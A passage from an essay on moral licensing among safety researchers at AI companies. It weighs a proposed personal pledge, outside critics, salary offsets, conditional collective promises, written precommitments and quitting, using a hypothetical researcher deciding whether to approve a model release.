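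Outside critics could counteract conformity, since they don't work in the same office, and dissonance, since they haven't signed anything they need to justify. They may also be unimpressed by a safety job, which would weaken licensing through reputation. But confidentiality makes it hard to consult them. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, reports that OpenAI accused the three researchers of sharing material with an outside safety organisation. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group it had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Gao asks people to expose only their ideas and their reasons for thinking their work helps, which needn't involve secrets. But without seeing the test results, a critic can't say much about whether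 Ruth should sign on Thursday.

Nobody appears to have tested the pledge. The closest evidence in its favour is the honour code in Burbano and Chiles's experiment, which reduced false reports of voicemails. But that code asked for honesty in a task lasting a few minutes, and participants could easily tell whether they had broken it. By contrast, the writing exercise that encouraged scientists to see themselves as conscientious did not make them less willing to take dubious shortcuts.

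Signing the pledge could itself become a credential, because it takes a minute and colleagues may admire it. The vaguer items carry the most risk. Everyone can see the breach if Ruth promises to do no capabilities work and then joins a capabilities team, but if she only promises to weigh up each project, almost any decision can pass as the result of careful weighing. The release study could easily test whether signing acts as a credential by having some participants sign the pledge before they read the file and the rest afterwards.

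A comparison between people who sign and people who don't would prove little. Gao says he has roughly followed these rules throughout his five years at OpenAI without formally pledging anything, so signing would not change his conduct.

### Money and collective promises

Another commenter proposed that staff offset the harm of capabilities work by donating part of their pay to safety causes, and named moral licensing as an effect to avoid. The concern is reasonable, because an offset lets people buy moral credit. One respondent guessed that a full offset would cost about 100 percent of a salary, on average. Others objected that no payment can make up for helping to end the world, or that a safety researcher who funds more safety research is only putting more into the same bet on safety research.

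One reply suggested giving away nearly everything above about $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity. Someone who gives to causes she believes in still has a reason to earn as much as possible, and so to do what the company asks. Wasting the money removes that reason. It also gives her little moral credit, since the donation does hardly any good.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* addresses the problem that a single objector achieves little. Each employee would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for some months if enough people at every frontier company promised the same. A website would publish running totals and keep the names secret until the condition was met, so people could see how many colleagues shared their doubts without exposing themselves. But signers would give up nothing until enough people had signed, and on the theory that licensing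 comes from good deeds that require little sacrifice, signing might make people feel that they had done their part. Ruth would give up even less, since the promise lets people come to work and do only safety work, which she already does.

Staff can also write down their limits in advance, and what they will do if the company crosses them. If Ruth had written in January that she would refuse to sign before the longest test finished, signing on Thursday would clearly break that commitment, and her record of safety work could no longer make it look like a judgement call. She could still change the rule, but she would have to notice she was changing it.

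### Whether to quit instead

One person replied to Gao that it is better for safety staff at the big companies to quit, because they enable capabilities work whatever they promise and the pledge will change little. Quitting would free them from their colleagues' daily influence and from depending on the company's pay, and Ruth would have no more releases to approve. Another commenter proposed that people worried about AI pledge never to take such jobs, which would keep them away from those incentives altogether.

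A defender of staying answered that when one worried researcher quits, the replacement will be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risks. If many such researchers had quit years ago, he argued, the companies would now disclose less about their models' failures and be less open to a pause or to regulation. The critic objected that this comparison leaves out what people can do after they leave. Ruth could put the same effort into opposing the company from outside, and the critic thought Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying.

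The disagreement is mostly about how much influence people have inside and outside the companies, and neither side offered measurements. If doing safety work gradually makes worried researchers easier to satisfy, as licensing predicts, a company that keeps them gains less caution than the defender expects. But if the work makes them more consistent, the company loses the people most likely to refuse to sign when they quit.
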